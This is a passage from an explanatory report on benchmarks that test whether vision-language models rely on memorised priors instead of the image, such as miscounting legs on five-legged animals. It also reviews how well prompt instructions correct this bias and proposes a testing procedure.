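Ma and colleagues found that models often disagree about the usual answer, so testers have to check what each model knows separately. They can then calculate accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, and the bias rate, the share that match the model's prior. When accuracy is low, the model is probably following its prior if the bias rate is high, and is more likely to be miscounting if the bias rate is also low.

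### The seven tasks in VLMBias

The five-legged dogs come from VLMBias, a benchmark in which Vo and colleagues applied most of these steps to seven kinds of picture. It contains 464 distinct pictures at three sizes each, or 1,392 images.

To make the animal pictures, the researchers had o4-mini list 100 well-known species. Gemini 2.0 Flash then drew each one from the side and added a leg in the middle of the body. The researchers ran each edit four times and kept only pictures with exactly one clear extra leg, which left 91 animals. They put the altered logos on athletes' shoes and on cars, partly to make the task harder. In early trials, some models had correctly counted the four stripes of an altered Adidas logo on a plain white background. VLMBias scores are therefore not estimates of how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. The researchers drew the pictures for the other five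 tasks with code.

The five models tested, all released in 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They correctly named the subject and gave the usual count for all 66 ordinary pictures. On the benchmark itself, they averaged 17.05% correct, and 75.70% of their answers matched the expected wrong answer.

| Task | What the researchers changed | Correct | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
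| Animals | Added one leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | Added stripes, curves, rings, points or prongs | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | Added or removed one star or stripe | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | Removed or replaced one piece | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | Added or removed one row or column | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Reversed the correct answer in half the pictures | 50.87% | 49.05% |
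| Patterned grids | Made one cell break the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Mean of the seven | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The optical illusions raise the average accuracy. They are yes/no questions, such as whether two circles are the same size, so guessing would score about 50%. The other six tasks ask for a count, and their mean is much lower:

(2.12 + 6.13 + 9.25 + 26.25 + 2.26 + 22.44) / 6 = 11.4%.

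The 50.87% accuracy on illusions averages two very different results. The models got 78.02% right on the classic versions, which make up half of the pictures and where the well-known answer is correct, but only 23.74% on the altered versions. The 49.05% bias rate for illusions is also misleading because it is simply the error rate, so it includes wrong answers on classic illusions, which go against the prior. Leaving the illusions out raises the mean bias rate from 75.70% to 80.1%.

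Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, answering 42.68% correctly on the classic illusions and 65.91% on the altered ones. This may reflect a tendency to report how the figures look, since the equal circles in a classic illusion look unequal. A preference for the famous answer cannot explain the result.

The patterned grids test whether a pattern within the picture misleads the model. Each grid has between 6 and 12 cells per side, and the number of dots or tally marks per cell rises steadily from the edge to the centre, except in one cell. The researchers invented these grids, so the models had no stored fact about them. When a model answered wrongly, it gave the number implied by the surrounding pattern 56.02% of the time. These errors are failures to read the picture, but they don't come from world knowledge. The five remaining tasks do set a count against a stored fact, and on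 those the mean accuracy is 9.2% and the mean bias rate is 87.5%.

These errors recur when the test is repeated. Over five runs of the whole benchmark, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer to each question 92.79% of the time. At least one of the five attempts was correct on only 26.55% of questions. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would therefore help very little.

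### Could the models see and count the parts?

Some of the altered details are small. The models scored 0.44% on car logos, where the badge fills little of the picture, and 17.57% on shoe logos. Vo and colleagues tested each picture at three sizes, and average accuracy rose only from 15.43% at 384 pixels to 18.28% at 1,152. Low resolution is therefore an unlikely explanation, but enlarging a photograph doesn't change how much of it the badge fills. Small details may well account for part of the failure on cars, but they are a poor explanation for the failure on mammals, whose legs take up a good part of the picture.

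People can see the extra legs easily if they have time. The researchers showed each of 78 people ten animal pictures, half of them altered, and varied the viewing time between participants. Those who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds got 50% of the altered ones right, and 34.44% of their answers matched the usual number. With two seconds, accuracy rose to 93.75% and the share of answers matching the usual number fell to 5%. So people also fall back on what they know when they see a picture only briefly. The comparison with models is limited because only 16 people had the two-second view, people chose from a list of options while the models wrote a number, and the study covered only animals.

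The possibility that the models cannot count is harder to rule out. They could have earned their perfect score on ordinary pictures from recall alone, so it isn't evidence that they can count. In the researchers' tests, for example, the models scored 0% on altered Sudoku and Go boards, but counting the lines on a Go board means counting to about 19, which they might be unable to do on any grid.

*Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check on whether models can count at all. Three open models, two versions of Qwen2.5-VL and one of Kimi-VL, were asked to count plain shapes such as black circles and stars. They were fairly accurate with fewer than ten shapes and got worse as the number grew. The paper also reproduced the VLMBias failures on animals and flags. The numbers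 of legs and logo stripes fall within the range these models could count, but the numbers of chess pieces and Go board lines do not, so the animals and logos are the best evidence in VLMBias that models follow the prior.

Small models may fail both because they rely on what they know about familiar subjects and because they count poorly. Vo and colleagues asked LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, to tell pictures of four rectangles from pictures of five. It was right 65.52% of the time, compared with 49.71% for four-legged and five-legged animals, where chance was 50%. The larger models seem able to count better than their first results suggested, since their mean accuracy rose to 38.14% when the researchers removed the backgrounds.

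Flaws in the generated images are another possible cause. A model might dismiss an extra leg as an artefact, or might share the blind spots of an image generator from the same company. Vo and colleagues found no clear sign of shared blind spots. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a lower bias rate than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both on logos made with OpenAI's GPT-4o (88.73% against 98.04%) and on animals made with Google's generator (79.67% against 100%). The models also failed on flags and boards drawn with code, which don't have these flaws. But those tasks also have the larger counts, so no single task in VLMBias rules out both poor counting and poor images.

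The wording of the question can also make a model rely more on prior knowledge. When Vo and colleagues named the subject, for example by changing "this puzzle" to "this Sudoku puzzle", accuracy fell from 16.59% to 14.18% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 20.25% to 13.16% for o4-mini. Most of o4-mini's loss came from chess pieces, where its accuracy dropped from 44.10% to 15.62%. Neither model's accuracy on animals changed, probably because it was already close to zero.

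The researchers' yes/no questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the correct answer was always "yes" for an ordinary picture and always "no" for an altered one. A model that said "yes" to everything would score 100% on the ordinary pictures and 0% on the altered ones. The five models scored 100% and 25.11% on questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The same problem affects a test in which the models saw the ordinary and altered animals side by side and had to say whether they had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always "no", and the models gave it only 11.76% of the time. Including pairs with equal numbers of legs would have shown whether the models were comparing the animals or just agreeing.

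### What the bias rate adds to accuracy

Vo and colleagues later tested two newer models from 2025, GPT-5 and Grok-4. GPT-5 was correct 30.72% of the time and had a bias rate of 57.36%, while Grok-4 was correct 17.71% of the time and had a bias rate of 54.32%. Grok-4 matched the prior slightly less often mainly because it made more miscounts. About 28% of its answers were wrong without matching the prior, compared with about 12% of GPT-5's. A low bias rate therefore shows that a model resists the prior only if its accuracy is also high.

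The exact figures for these two models may be unreliable. Elsewhere in the same work, Grok-4's bias rate is 64.22%, which would make it worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Each model also has the same listed accuracy on game boards as on patterned grids, 18.15% for GPT-5 and 8.93% for Grok-4. GPT-5's figure cannot be right for the boards, because no whole number of correct answers out of 168 gives 18.15%. This looks like a copying error, and it could shift GPT-5's average by a few points.

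GPT-5's improvement was also uneven. It scored 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on animals' legs, where it had barely improved. A tester who reported only the average would miss this difference.

### Tests that control for other explanations

A model can fail a counterfactual question because it relies on prior knowledge instead of the picture, lacks the relevant knowledge, cannot recognise the subject, or avoids stating anything untrue about the real world. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) try to separate these causes in *VLind-Bench* by giving the model four tests for each item. In one item, the Statue of Liberty holds a sword instead of a torch.

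- The knowledge test shows an ordinary picture of the statue. The model must judge, by common sense, whether the statue holds a torch and whether it holds a sword.
- The perception test shows the altered picture. The model must say whether it contains the Statue of Liberty and whether it contains an umbrella.
- The commonsense bias test adds a sentence saying that the statue holds a sword, and tells the model to follow that sentence.
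- The language prior test removes the sentence, so the model has to find the sword in the picture.

Each test pairs a true statement with a false one, and the model passes only if it judges both correctly. A model that always answers "true" therefore fails every test, which solves the problem with the VLMBias yes/no questions. The score on the final test covers only items for which the model passed every earlier test.

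Counting only the items on which a model passed the earlier tests can change how two models compare. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B each passed the final test on about 21% of all items. On the items where each had passed the earlier tests, LLaVA scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP 14.6%. Much of LLaVA's failure came from missing knowledge or other weaknesses, so its raw score exaggerated its reliance on the prior.

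The staged tests have a gap, though, because the perception test checks whether the model sees the statue but not whether it sees the sword. A model could pass the first three tests, miss the sword and appear to be following its prior. A better perception test would show the sword in an unfamiliar figure's hand.

GPT-4o scored 89.8% on the final VLind-Bench test in 2024, but a year later newer models averaged 17.05% on VLMBias. The most important difference seems to be that VLind-Bench's statements mention the sword, which tells the model what to look for, while a VLMBias question about the number of legs gives no hint that anything has changed. VLind-Bench also tells the model to forget common sense and follow the context, but that probably matters little, since a similar instruction raised VLMBias accuracy by less than two points.

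Lee and colleagues also show how much work the human checks take. Three graduate students voted on each item. They cut 550 written scenarios to 421, then accepted 2,274 of the 5,052 altered images made for those scenarios. Only 302 scenarios had at least one usable picture.

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that a model could learn to give any answer except the usual one if every test picture is altered. Its benchmark, ViLP, has 300 questions, each with three pictures and three different answers. One picture fits the usual answer and the other two contradict it. For a question about the shape of a football, one picture might show a sphere and another a ring. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer each time and gets at most one of the three right.

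Luo and colleagues state what makes a good item in terms of probabilities. If Q is the question, I the picture, a_prior the usual answer and a_test the answer that the picture supports, then a good item needs

- P(a_prior | Q) to be high and P(a_test | Q) to be low, so that the text alone points to the usual answer;
- P(a_test | Q, I) to be high and P(a_prior | Q, I) to be low, so that the picture clearly changes the answer.

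The researchers used human judgement to decide whether an item met these conditions. People scored about 98% on the finished benchmark, and GPT-4o scored 66.17%. The researchers also tried more realistic images and found that these could make the task harder, which counts against the idea that models fail merely because the pictures look strange.

ViLP is less neutral than VLMBias because each question begins with a fact that points to the usual answer. A model may give that answer because the question suggests it, not because of anything the model learned in training. Vo and colleagues note that ViLP also has a version without these facts, but they object that some of its questions are ambiguous. One asks which animal in the picture stores fat in its humps, and the animal shown is a horse with humps, which someone could reasonably call a strange camel. Counting questions avoid this ambiguity,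 but they make up only 12 of ViLP's 300 questions.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) returns to counting, mostly with small numbers. It contains 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures of 379 subjects, from parrots to the Starbucks logo. In each altered picture, software outlined the whole subject, then a person drew a box around the parts to count, such as legs. Researchers can use these marks to test whether a model used the available evidence, either by blurring everything except those parts or by measuring how much attention the model pays to them.

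Each question has four options: the correct count, the usual count and two other numbers. If a model picked its wrong answers at random, a third of them would match the usual count. Across 16 models, 77% of wrong answers matched it. This shows a strong pull towards the usual count, but it doesn't prove that the models could have counted correctly, because a model that cannot count the legs also has good reason to guess the usual number.

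Alzahrani and colleagues found a higher bias rate when they removed parts than when they added them. The rate was 64–67% for removals, such as taking away one leg of a four-legged animal, and 22–36% for additions. An inspector who wants a model to find missing bolts should therefore test it on missing parts, because a good score on extra parts could give false confidence.

Accuracy also varied from 20% for insects and similar creatures to 82% for houses and other buildings. Models probably have a weaker prior about how many chimneys a cottage has than about how many legs a fly has. They scored 78% on flags, whereas the models tested in VLMBias scored only 9.25% on that benchmark's flags. The kind of change may explain much of this gap. Alzahrani and colleagues give the example of a Japanese flag with two red circles instead of one, while VLMBias includes a US flag with 14 stripes instead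 of 13. It is hard to judge how difficult a flag question is without knowing the count and the size of the change.

Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal" to test whether naming the subject matters. On average, this made almost no difference to accuracy or bias. The picture alone was enough to trigger the usual count. Together with the unchanged animal scores in VLMBias, this suggests that a neutral question is sensible but will not prevent the error.

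PriVE-Bench, the benchmark in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, has 1,469 altered pictures based on 722 originals. The researchers tested each model on the original alone, the altered picture alone, and both together. Results on the originals show how often a model answers that kind of question correctly when nothing in the picture is unusual. GPT-5 got 78.3% right on originals and 46.7% on altered pictures, with a bias rate of 51.3%. Since it also failed on 21.7% of the originals, the alterations account for only part of its 53.3% error rate on the altered pictures.

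Showing both pictures together helped seven of the eight models. GPT-5 gained 7.8 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.7 and Gemma 3 12B lost 8.0. A reference picture can make a change easier to notice, but it also gives the model more to compare. With two pictures, questions about counts and logos became easier, but questions about whether an object part was present became harder.

The main PriVE-Bench prompts remind the model of the usual fact before asking about the picture. The researchers intended this as a stress test, so the bias rates are probably higher than a neutral question would produce. A language model graded the written answers from a description of the correct and biased responses, without seeing the pictures, and it may have made some mistakes. The benchmark is most useful for comparing the same model across the three ways of showing the pictures.

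One of its domains extends the method to medical images, where removing or adding a body part would be hard to do convincingly. The researchers swapped the tumour region between two kinds of MRI scan of the same brain slice, so the surrounding tissue looks like one kind of scan and the tumour like the other. The model has to notice the mismatch but does not have to make a diagnosis. This is a good test of whether a model examines a region or just judges the whole scan, though it does not show how well the model would read a real scan.

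### Larger and newer models

Larger open models were more biased in VLMBias. The bias rate rose from 58.96% in the 12-billion-parameter version of Pixtral to 72.31% in the 124-billion-parameter version, and from 52.56% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 67.94% in the 72-billion-parameter version. Vo and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger priors because they have learned more.

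Accuracy changed much less, rising from 12.15% to 13.60% for Pixtral and falling from 16.62% to 13.87% for Qwen. The larger models differed mostly in the kind of mistake they made, giving the usual number more often and other wrong answers less often. Those other errors fell from about 29% to 14% of answers for Pixtral and from 31% to 18% for Qwen.

Other tests had the opposite result. Lee and colleagues found that larger models in the LLaVA and InstructBLIP families relied less on the prior. Alzahrani and colleagues found that accuracy rose and bias fell with size in every open family they tested except Gemma 3. The VLMBias finding is based on two pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025, so it suggests that size alone does not guarantee improvement, but it does not establish a general rule.

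The CounterCount results include several models from 2026. With reasoning turned off, the 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, with a bias rate of 39.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures than both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Accuracy on ordinary pictures would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing among these models for this purpose.

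People scored 97.5% on the same altered pictures. The comparison somewhat favors people, because each human answer was the majority vote of 25 annotators. The annotators had also passed a screening test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect odd counts. But these advantages don't easily explain a 48-point gap.

CounterCount has smaller numbers and larger changes than VLMBias, so the rise from 17.05% in VLMBias to 49.5% in CounterCount can't be read as a year's progress. CounterCount also has multiple-choice answers, but the format matters little, since the models still averaged 46.8% when they had to write the number themselves. A fair measure of progress would test old and new models on the same pictures. On VLMBias, GPT-5 beat the best of the original five models by about ten points, and much of that gain came from chess.

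Some models from 2026 clearly still have this problem, but these scores don't show how the strongest ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, would do when allowed to reason. Alzahrani and colleagues turned on reasoning for four open models, two from Qwen3.5 and two from Gemma 4, and accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points. In models like these, reasoning corrects only a small share of the errors.

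## Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy is an instruction. For example, a user asking how many legs a dog has in a picture can tell the model to ignore what it knows about dogs. In tests on models from 2025 and early 2026, such instructions often changed the answers but seldom made them much more accurate.

### Adding the rule to a question

Vo and colleagues put an instruction before the VLMBias questions that began "Do not assume from prior knowledge" and told the model to answer only from what was visible. In a separate test, they left out this instruction and asked the model to double-check its answer.

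| Model | No added prompt | Image-only rule | Double-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% | 19.72% | 20.22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.59% | 19.29% | 20.86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88% | 14.38% | 16.00% |
| o3 | 18.50% | 18.94% | 21.02% |
| o4-mini | 20.25% | 22.25% | 20.61% |
| Mean | 17.05% | 18.92% | 19.75% |

The rule added 1.87 points on average, and the request to double-check added 2.70. The request does not mention prior knowledge, yet it helped more than the rule did in four of the five models. Some of the rule's small benefit may therefore come from making the model more careful rather than from banning prior knowledge. For GPT-4.1 and o3, the rule's benefit was about half a point, which could be chance, since o4-mini's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.68 points across five runs on the same questions.

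Words in the picture had a larger effect than the rule. When the researchers wrote the subject's name above the image ("Adidas" above the shoes, for example), average accuracy fell by 4.49 points. They did not test the caption and the rule together, but anyone who relies on such a rule should check whether the pictures have labels.

A more detailed instruction did no better on the animal pictures. It told the models to "locate each leg individually, count them one by one" and then give the number. Accuracy rose from 2.12% to 2.80%, and the bias rate fell only from 94.14% to 93.05%. Asking the models how sure they were did not expose the errors either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini reported an average confidence of 91.25% on questions where their average accuracy was 17.89%.

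None of these prompts warns the model that the picture may be unusual. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models relied more on the image when given a cue that the counts might be unusual. Such a cue lowers the odds of the usual answer rather than forbidding the model to use it.

### Giving examples and hints

Vo and colleagues tested stronger versions of this cue on two models, using the animal pictures. They first showed each model two labelled examples, one ordinary animal with four legs and one altered animal with five. They then added a note to the labels that someone had verified the number of legs. In the last version, they also included a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs.

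| Prompt | GPT-4.1 correct | GPT-4.1 bias rate | o4-mini correct | o4-mini bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.52% | 79.67% | 0.18% | 97.25% |
| Two labelled examples | 25.27% | 70.70% | 1.84% | 80.51% |
| Examples with "verified" labels | 23.81% | 72.53% | 2.57% | 77.94% |
| Verified labels and hint | 60.81% | 30.40% | 8.30% | 13.04% |

With the hint, o4-mini almost stopped giving the usual number, but it rarely gave the right one. Instead, 78.66% of its answers were wrong in some other way, compared with 2.57% when it received only the question. The hint ruled out the usual number, but the model still had to count the legs to find the correct one.

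In some of its written responses, o4-mini questioned whether the labels were accurate, so the researchers say it distrusted them. They may be right, but a model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its answer. Distrust of the labels also does not explain why o4-mini kept miscounting after it had accepted that the number was unusual.

GPT-4.1's score rose to 60.81%, but the test cannot show whether the model was counting legs or copying the altered example. Every animal in the question set had one extra leg, and 68 of the 91 were mammals with five, so a model that always copied "five" from the example would have scored 74.7%. A tester could distinguish counting from copying by giving the same examples and hint, then asking about a three-legged dog. Giving the hint with an ordinary dog would test whether the model rejects "four" even when it is correct.

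The hint also has little practical use, because a user who knows which pictures are unusual has already done most of the inspection. Labelled examples are more practical because the same ones can be used with every question. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports more favourable results for examples and covers other changes, such as the direction an object faces. If only the altered examples came from an image generator, a model could learn to give unusual answers whenever a picture looked generated, which could inflate the results. The paper therefore passes the ordinary examples through the same generator, keeping the visible fact unchanged.

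### Separating the illusion from the comparison

An instruction to use the image can also make a model worse at questions it would otherwise get right. The VLMBias researchers could not have detected this with the animals, because they tested the instruction only on altered ones. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both altered and unaltered pictures with VI-Probe, a benchmark built from 27 classic optical illusions.

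In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one of them and small circles surround the other. A model that has learned the textbook answer can say "the same size" without comparing anything. VI-Probe has four main versions of each illusion:

- The original illusion has two equal circles with their surroundings.
- The altered illusion has the same surroundings, but the two circles really do differ in size.
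- The original control has two equal circles without the surroundings.
- The altered control has two circles of different sizes without the surroundings.

The altered versions come in ten strengths, from a slight difference to a large one. For each picture, the researchers asked two opposite questions, such as whether the circles were the same size and whether they were different. The model had to answer both correctly to get credit, so it could not score well by always saying "yes".

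As with the illusions in VLMBias, an average over original and altered pictures hides large differences. Eleven of the fifteen models tested averaged between 46% and 49%. Among them, GPT-5 scored 91.72% on original illusions and 4.45% on altered ones, while GPT-5 Nano scored 46.21% and 47.41%.

To find out how much of a drop comes from the illusion, Sun and colleagues compare it with the drop on the controls. If A is accuracy, their illusion multiplier is

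R = |A(original illusion) − A(altered illusion)| / |A(original control) − A(altered control)|.

They add 0.001 to the denominator so that it can never be zero. GPT-5 scored 96.55% on original controls and 52.24% on altered ones, so

R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97.

The alteration lowered GPT-5's accuracy about twice as much when the familiar illusion was present. Even in the controls, which had no surroundings, GPT-5 failed on nearly half of the altered pairs, so some of its errors on the illusions probably come from difficulty spotting a small difference. But that difficulty cannot explain all of them, because GPT-5's accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength.

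R was 1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers interpret R above 1 as a sign that memory overrides vision, and R below 1 as a sign of weak vision. Weak vision fits the result for the small Qwen model, which scored only 22.41% on the original illusions, so its accuracy could not fall much.

The multiplier R can mislead because it ignores the direction of the change. GPT-4o-mini scored 19.83% on original size illusions and 66.94% on altered ones. Reciting the textbook answer would produce the opposite pattern, yet the model's R was 1.15. Reports that use R should also give the four accuracies.

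The researchers also removed the objects to be compared and left only the surroundings. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, this left arrowheads with no lines between them. When asked whether the two lines were equal in length, GPT-5 gave the textbook answer every time. The question implies that there are lines, much as the questions in the missing-image tests implied that there was an image, but the result confirms that the arrowheads are enough to produce the answer.

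### What the instruction did to the illusions

VI-Probe used a much longer rule than VLMBias did, and put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sends ahead of the user's question. The rule told the model to disregard language priors, "set aside world knowledge and assumptions", and avoid relying on typical patterns. It also told the model to weigh the visual evidence that the two targets were equal, then weigh the evidence that they were not, and choose the better match.

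The researchers tested this rule on the 11 illusions of size and length. Each cell below gives accuracy without the rule, then with it.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.35% → 14.05% | 1.98% → 65.95% | 100% → 100% | 59.92% → 65.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71.90% → 53.72% | 30.41% → 51.57% | 96.69% → 95.87% | 67.52% → 66.36% |
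| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.15% → 30.58% | 46.86% → 65.45% | 97.52% → 64.46% | 56.36% → 77.60% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.21% → 65.29% | 2.23% → 22.89% | 100% → 100% | 15.62% → 55.70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.57% → 38.02% | 17.36% → 30.66% | 84.30% → 99.17% | 6.86% → 11.57% |

The rule raised accuracy on the altered illusions in all fifteen models and lowered it on the originals in twelve. GPT-5 changed the most, gaining 63.97 points on the altered illusions and losing 84.30 on the originals, so the unweighted mean of its two scores fell from about 50% to 40%.

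Sun and colleagues call this mode switching. On their account, GPT-5 either retrieves a memorised answer or analyses the picture, and the instruction moves it from one mode to the other. They take the 65.95% as evidence that GPT-5 could see the differences all along.

A simpler explanation is that the instruction made the models more likely to answer "different" in general. The circles in the original controls are equal and there is no illusion to recall, so such a shift should produce errors on them. This seems to have happened in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which lost 33 points on the original controls and gained 21 on the altered ones. GPT-5 stayed at 100% on the original controls, so it had not become more likely to say "different" about every picture.

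But the results for GPT-5 do not fit mode switching well either. If the instruction had made it analyse the pictures accurately, it should have recognised that the circles in the original illusions were equal, as it did in the controls. It managed this only 14.05% of the time. A model that ignored the sizes, but answered each pair of opposite questions consistently, would average 50% over original and altered illusions. GPT-5 averaged 40% with the instruction, and none of the fifteen models averaged more than 55%. So the scores are no evidence that the instruction helped GPT-5 tell equal circles from unequal ones inside an illusion. They fit a narrower shift, in which GPT-5 came to favour "different" only when the surroundings were present.

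The wording of the rule may have caused that shift. It called for a judgment based on "direct visual perception", and the circles in an Ebbinghaus illusion do look different to a person. A model could have taken the rule as a request to report how the figure looks, which would make "different" a reasonable answer for the originals. The controls would be unaffected, because equal circles without surroundings look equal. Asking whether a ruler would give the same length for both lines would remove this ambiguity, but VI-Probe has no such version. The procedure might also have contributed by making the model explicitly consider the "not equal" option.

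The instruction did help some models with plain comparison. Qwen3-VL-32B improved by 40 points on altered controls with no loss on the originals, but its mean on the illusions fell from 48.2% to 44.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved on all four kinds of picture. Sun and colleagues think that small models like this one gain because they have weaker memories of the illusions to overcome. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had given the same answer to both of the opposite questions on 46.82% of pictures, so a detailed procedure could also have helped by making its answers more consistent, even if its perception did not improve.

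### Asking for both answers

An instruction that controls a model should work in both directions. If a picture shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert, the model should say that desert surrounds the tower when told to use the picture, and that the city does when told to ignore it. A model that says "desert" both times answers the first request correctly, but not because of the instruction.

Li and colleagues built WhatIfVis on this principle. It has 3,049 altered pictures covering colour, count, size, weight, and a broad category of places, times and other associations. The question stays the same while the instruction is either to "consider only the image" or to "ignore the image". The researchers also supplied the opening words of the answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by", so the model could not reason before answering.

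Their main measure is pair accuracy. For each item, let c be the answer in the picture and u the usual answer. Then

pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[p(c | use) > p(u | use)] × 1[p(u | ignore) > p(c | ignore)].

Here N is the number of items, p is the probability the model gives an answer under each instruction, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An item counts only if "desert" is more probable under one instruction and "city" is more probable under the other. A model that ignores the instruction scores 0%, and one that picks at random each time scores 25%.

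Six small open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families averaged 14.7% before any extra training. A stricter measure, which requires the model to write each answer exactly, gave 8.2%. Fine-tuning and steering raised the scores, but they change the model itself and not just the user's instructions.

The researchers also replaced each picture with a sentence stating the same unusual fact, and told the models either to use the sentence or to ignore it. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first three by subtraction.

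| Behaviour, averaged over six models | Evidence in an image | Evidence in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence when told to use it | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Gives the usual answer when told to ignore the evidence | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| Does both (pair accuracy) | 14.7% | 43.4% |
| Follows the evidence under both instructions | 31.0% | 30.5% |
| Gives the usual answer under both instructions | 54.2% | 26.1% |

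When given images, the models followed the image 45.7% of the time, but switching between the two instructions changed their preferred answer on only 14.7% of items. On most of the items where they followed the image, they would have done so under either instruction.

In the table, models were about equally likely to keep following evidence they had been told to ignore whether it was in a picture or a sentence. But they gave the usual answer, whatever the instruction, about twice as often when the evidence was in a picture. The sentence version is easier because a model can copy "desert" from a sentence but has to recognise it in a picture. Li and colleagues therefore treat the sentence scores as an upper limit on what they might expect from images.

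The gap in pair accuracy between sentences and images was wider for the larger model in each family. It grew from 9.1 to 20.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL, from 18.0 to 55.8 for Qwen3.5, and from 26.8 to 41.5 for Gemma 4. Scores on a text-only test of instruction-following would therefore be a poor guide to how well a model obeys an image-only rule.

The kind of fact mattered as much as the form of the evidence. Pair accuracy with images was 32.8% for colour and 20.8% for places, times and associations, but only 2.8% for counts and 0.5% for weight. The models reached 60.4% on counts when a sentence stated the fact, so they could follow an instruction about a number given in words. Small models might be unable to count the parts in a picture, although Li and colleagues could reconstruct the altered counts from the models' internal activations. The weight score is less certain than the others because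 it comes from only 67 pictures.

The models also leaned towards the usual answer on counts, weights and places, but towards the picture on colour and size. In one example, a model that saw a watermelon with a red rind still answered "red" when told to ignore the image. The colour result agrees with Lietzow and colleagues' findings on recoloured strawberries and elephants, though the two studies are not fully independent because both took colour pictures from the same earlier dataset. Still, a small open model may not need an image-only rule to report an object's colour from the picture, but such a rule is not enough for counting.

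These scores come from models of at most 9 billion parameters that had to answer immediately. Larger models with time to reason may follow the instruction better. The large change in GPT-5's results in VI-Probe confirms that a system prompt can strongly affect a large model, but a separate test is needed to show whether the effect is an improvement.

### How to test an instruction before relying on it

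The three experiments leave different gaps. Vo and colleagues tested the rule only on altered pictures, apart from the optical illusions. Sun and colleagues changed several things in one prompt, and Li and colleagues had no matched ordinary pictures or control images. A tester can fill all three gaps by adding six steps to the earlier procedure for counterfactual images.

1. Write a second version of each question that adds only the rule.
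2. Alter the pictures in both directions, with three-legged dogs as well as five-legged ones, so that no single unusual answer is always right.
3. Include control images with the usual number of parts as well as the altered number. Four and five plain posts would do for the dogs.
4. Ask both versions of the question about every ordinary, altered and control picture, several times.
5. Count an item as passed only if the model is right about both the ordinary picture and its altered version under the same prompt.
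6. Run a plain request to double-check as a comparison. If it helps as much as the rule, the ban on prior knowledge is probably not what helps.

Scoring in pairs matters because different averages of the same results can move in opposite directions. With the instruction, GPT-5's mean score on the size illusions fell from 50% to 40% when original and altered pictures counted equally. VI-Probe has ten altered pictures for every original, so an average over all the pictures would have risen from about 11% to 61%. Neither average measures how often GPT-5 was right about both pictures in a pair. That share can't exceed its score on whichever kind of picture it did worse on, so it was at most 1.98% without the instruction and at most 14.05% with it. The instruction may have helped a little, but GPT-5 still failed on at least 85.95% of pairs.

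The pattern across the sets can also suggest what the rule has done.

| What happens when the rule is added | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Altered pictures improve, while ordinary pictures and controls hold steady | The model makes better use of the picture |
| Altered pictures improve, while ordinary pictures and controls with the usual number get worse | The model favours unusual answers everywhere, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite seems to have done |
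| Altered pictures improve and ordinary pictures get worse, while controls hold steady | The model favours unusual answers when it recognises the subject, as GPT-5 may have done |
| Prior-matching answers fall and other errors rise | The model has dropped the usual answer but cannot find the right one, as happened with o4-mini |
| Nothing changes, and the model also fails on the controls | The model probably cannot read this property, so rewording the rule is unlikely to help |

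These steps are enough for a one-way rule such as "count only what you see". If a product must switch between the picture and general knowledge on request, the tester should also test the instruction to ignore the image, and report pair accuracy separately for each property, since a model may follow the instructions for colour but not for counts.

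## Identifying people, species and places by visible features only

A model can count a dog's legs without any information about that particular dog, but it needs such information to name the dog, because a name is hardly ever visible in the subject itself. A model that answers "Who is this?" or "What species is this?" has to get the name from somewhere, so for these questions an image-only rule can only restrict the name's source.

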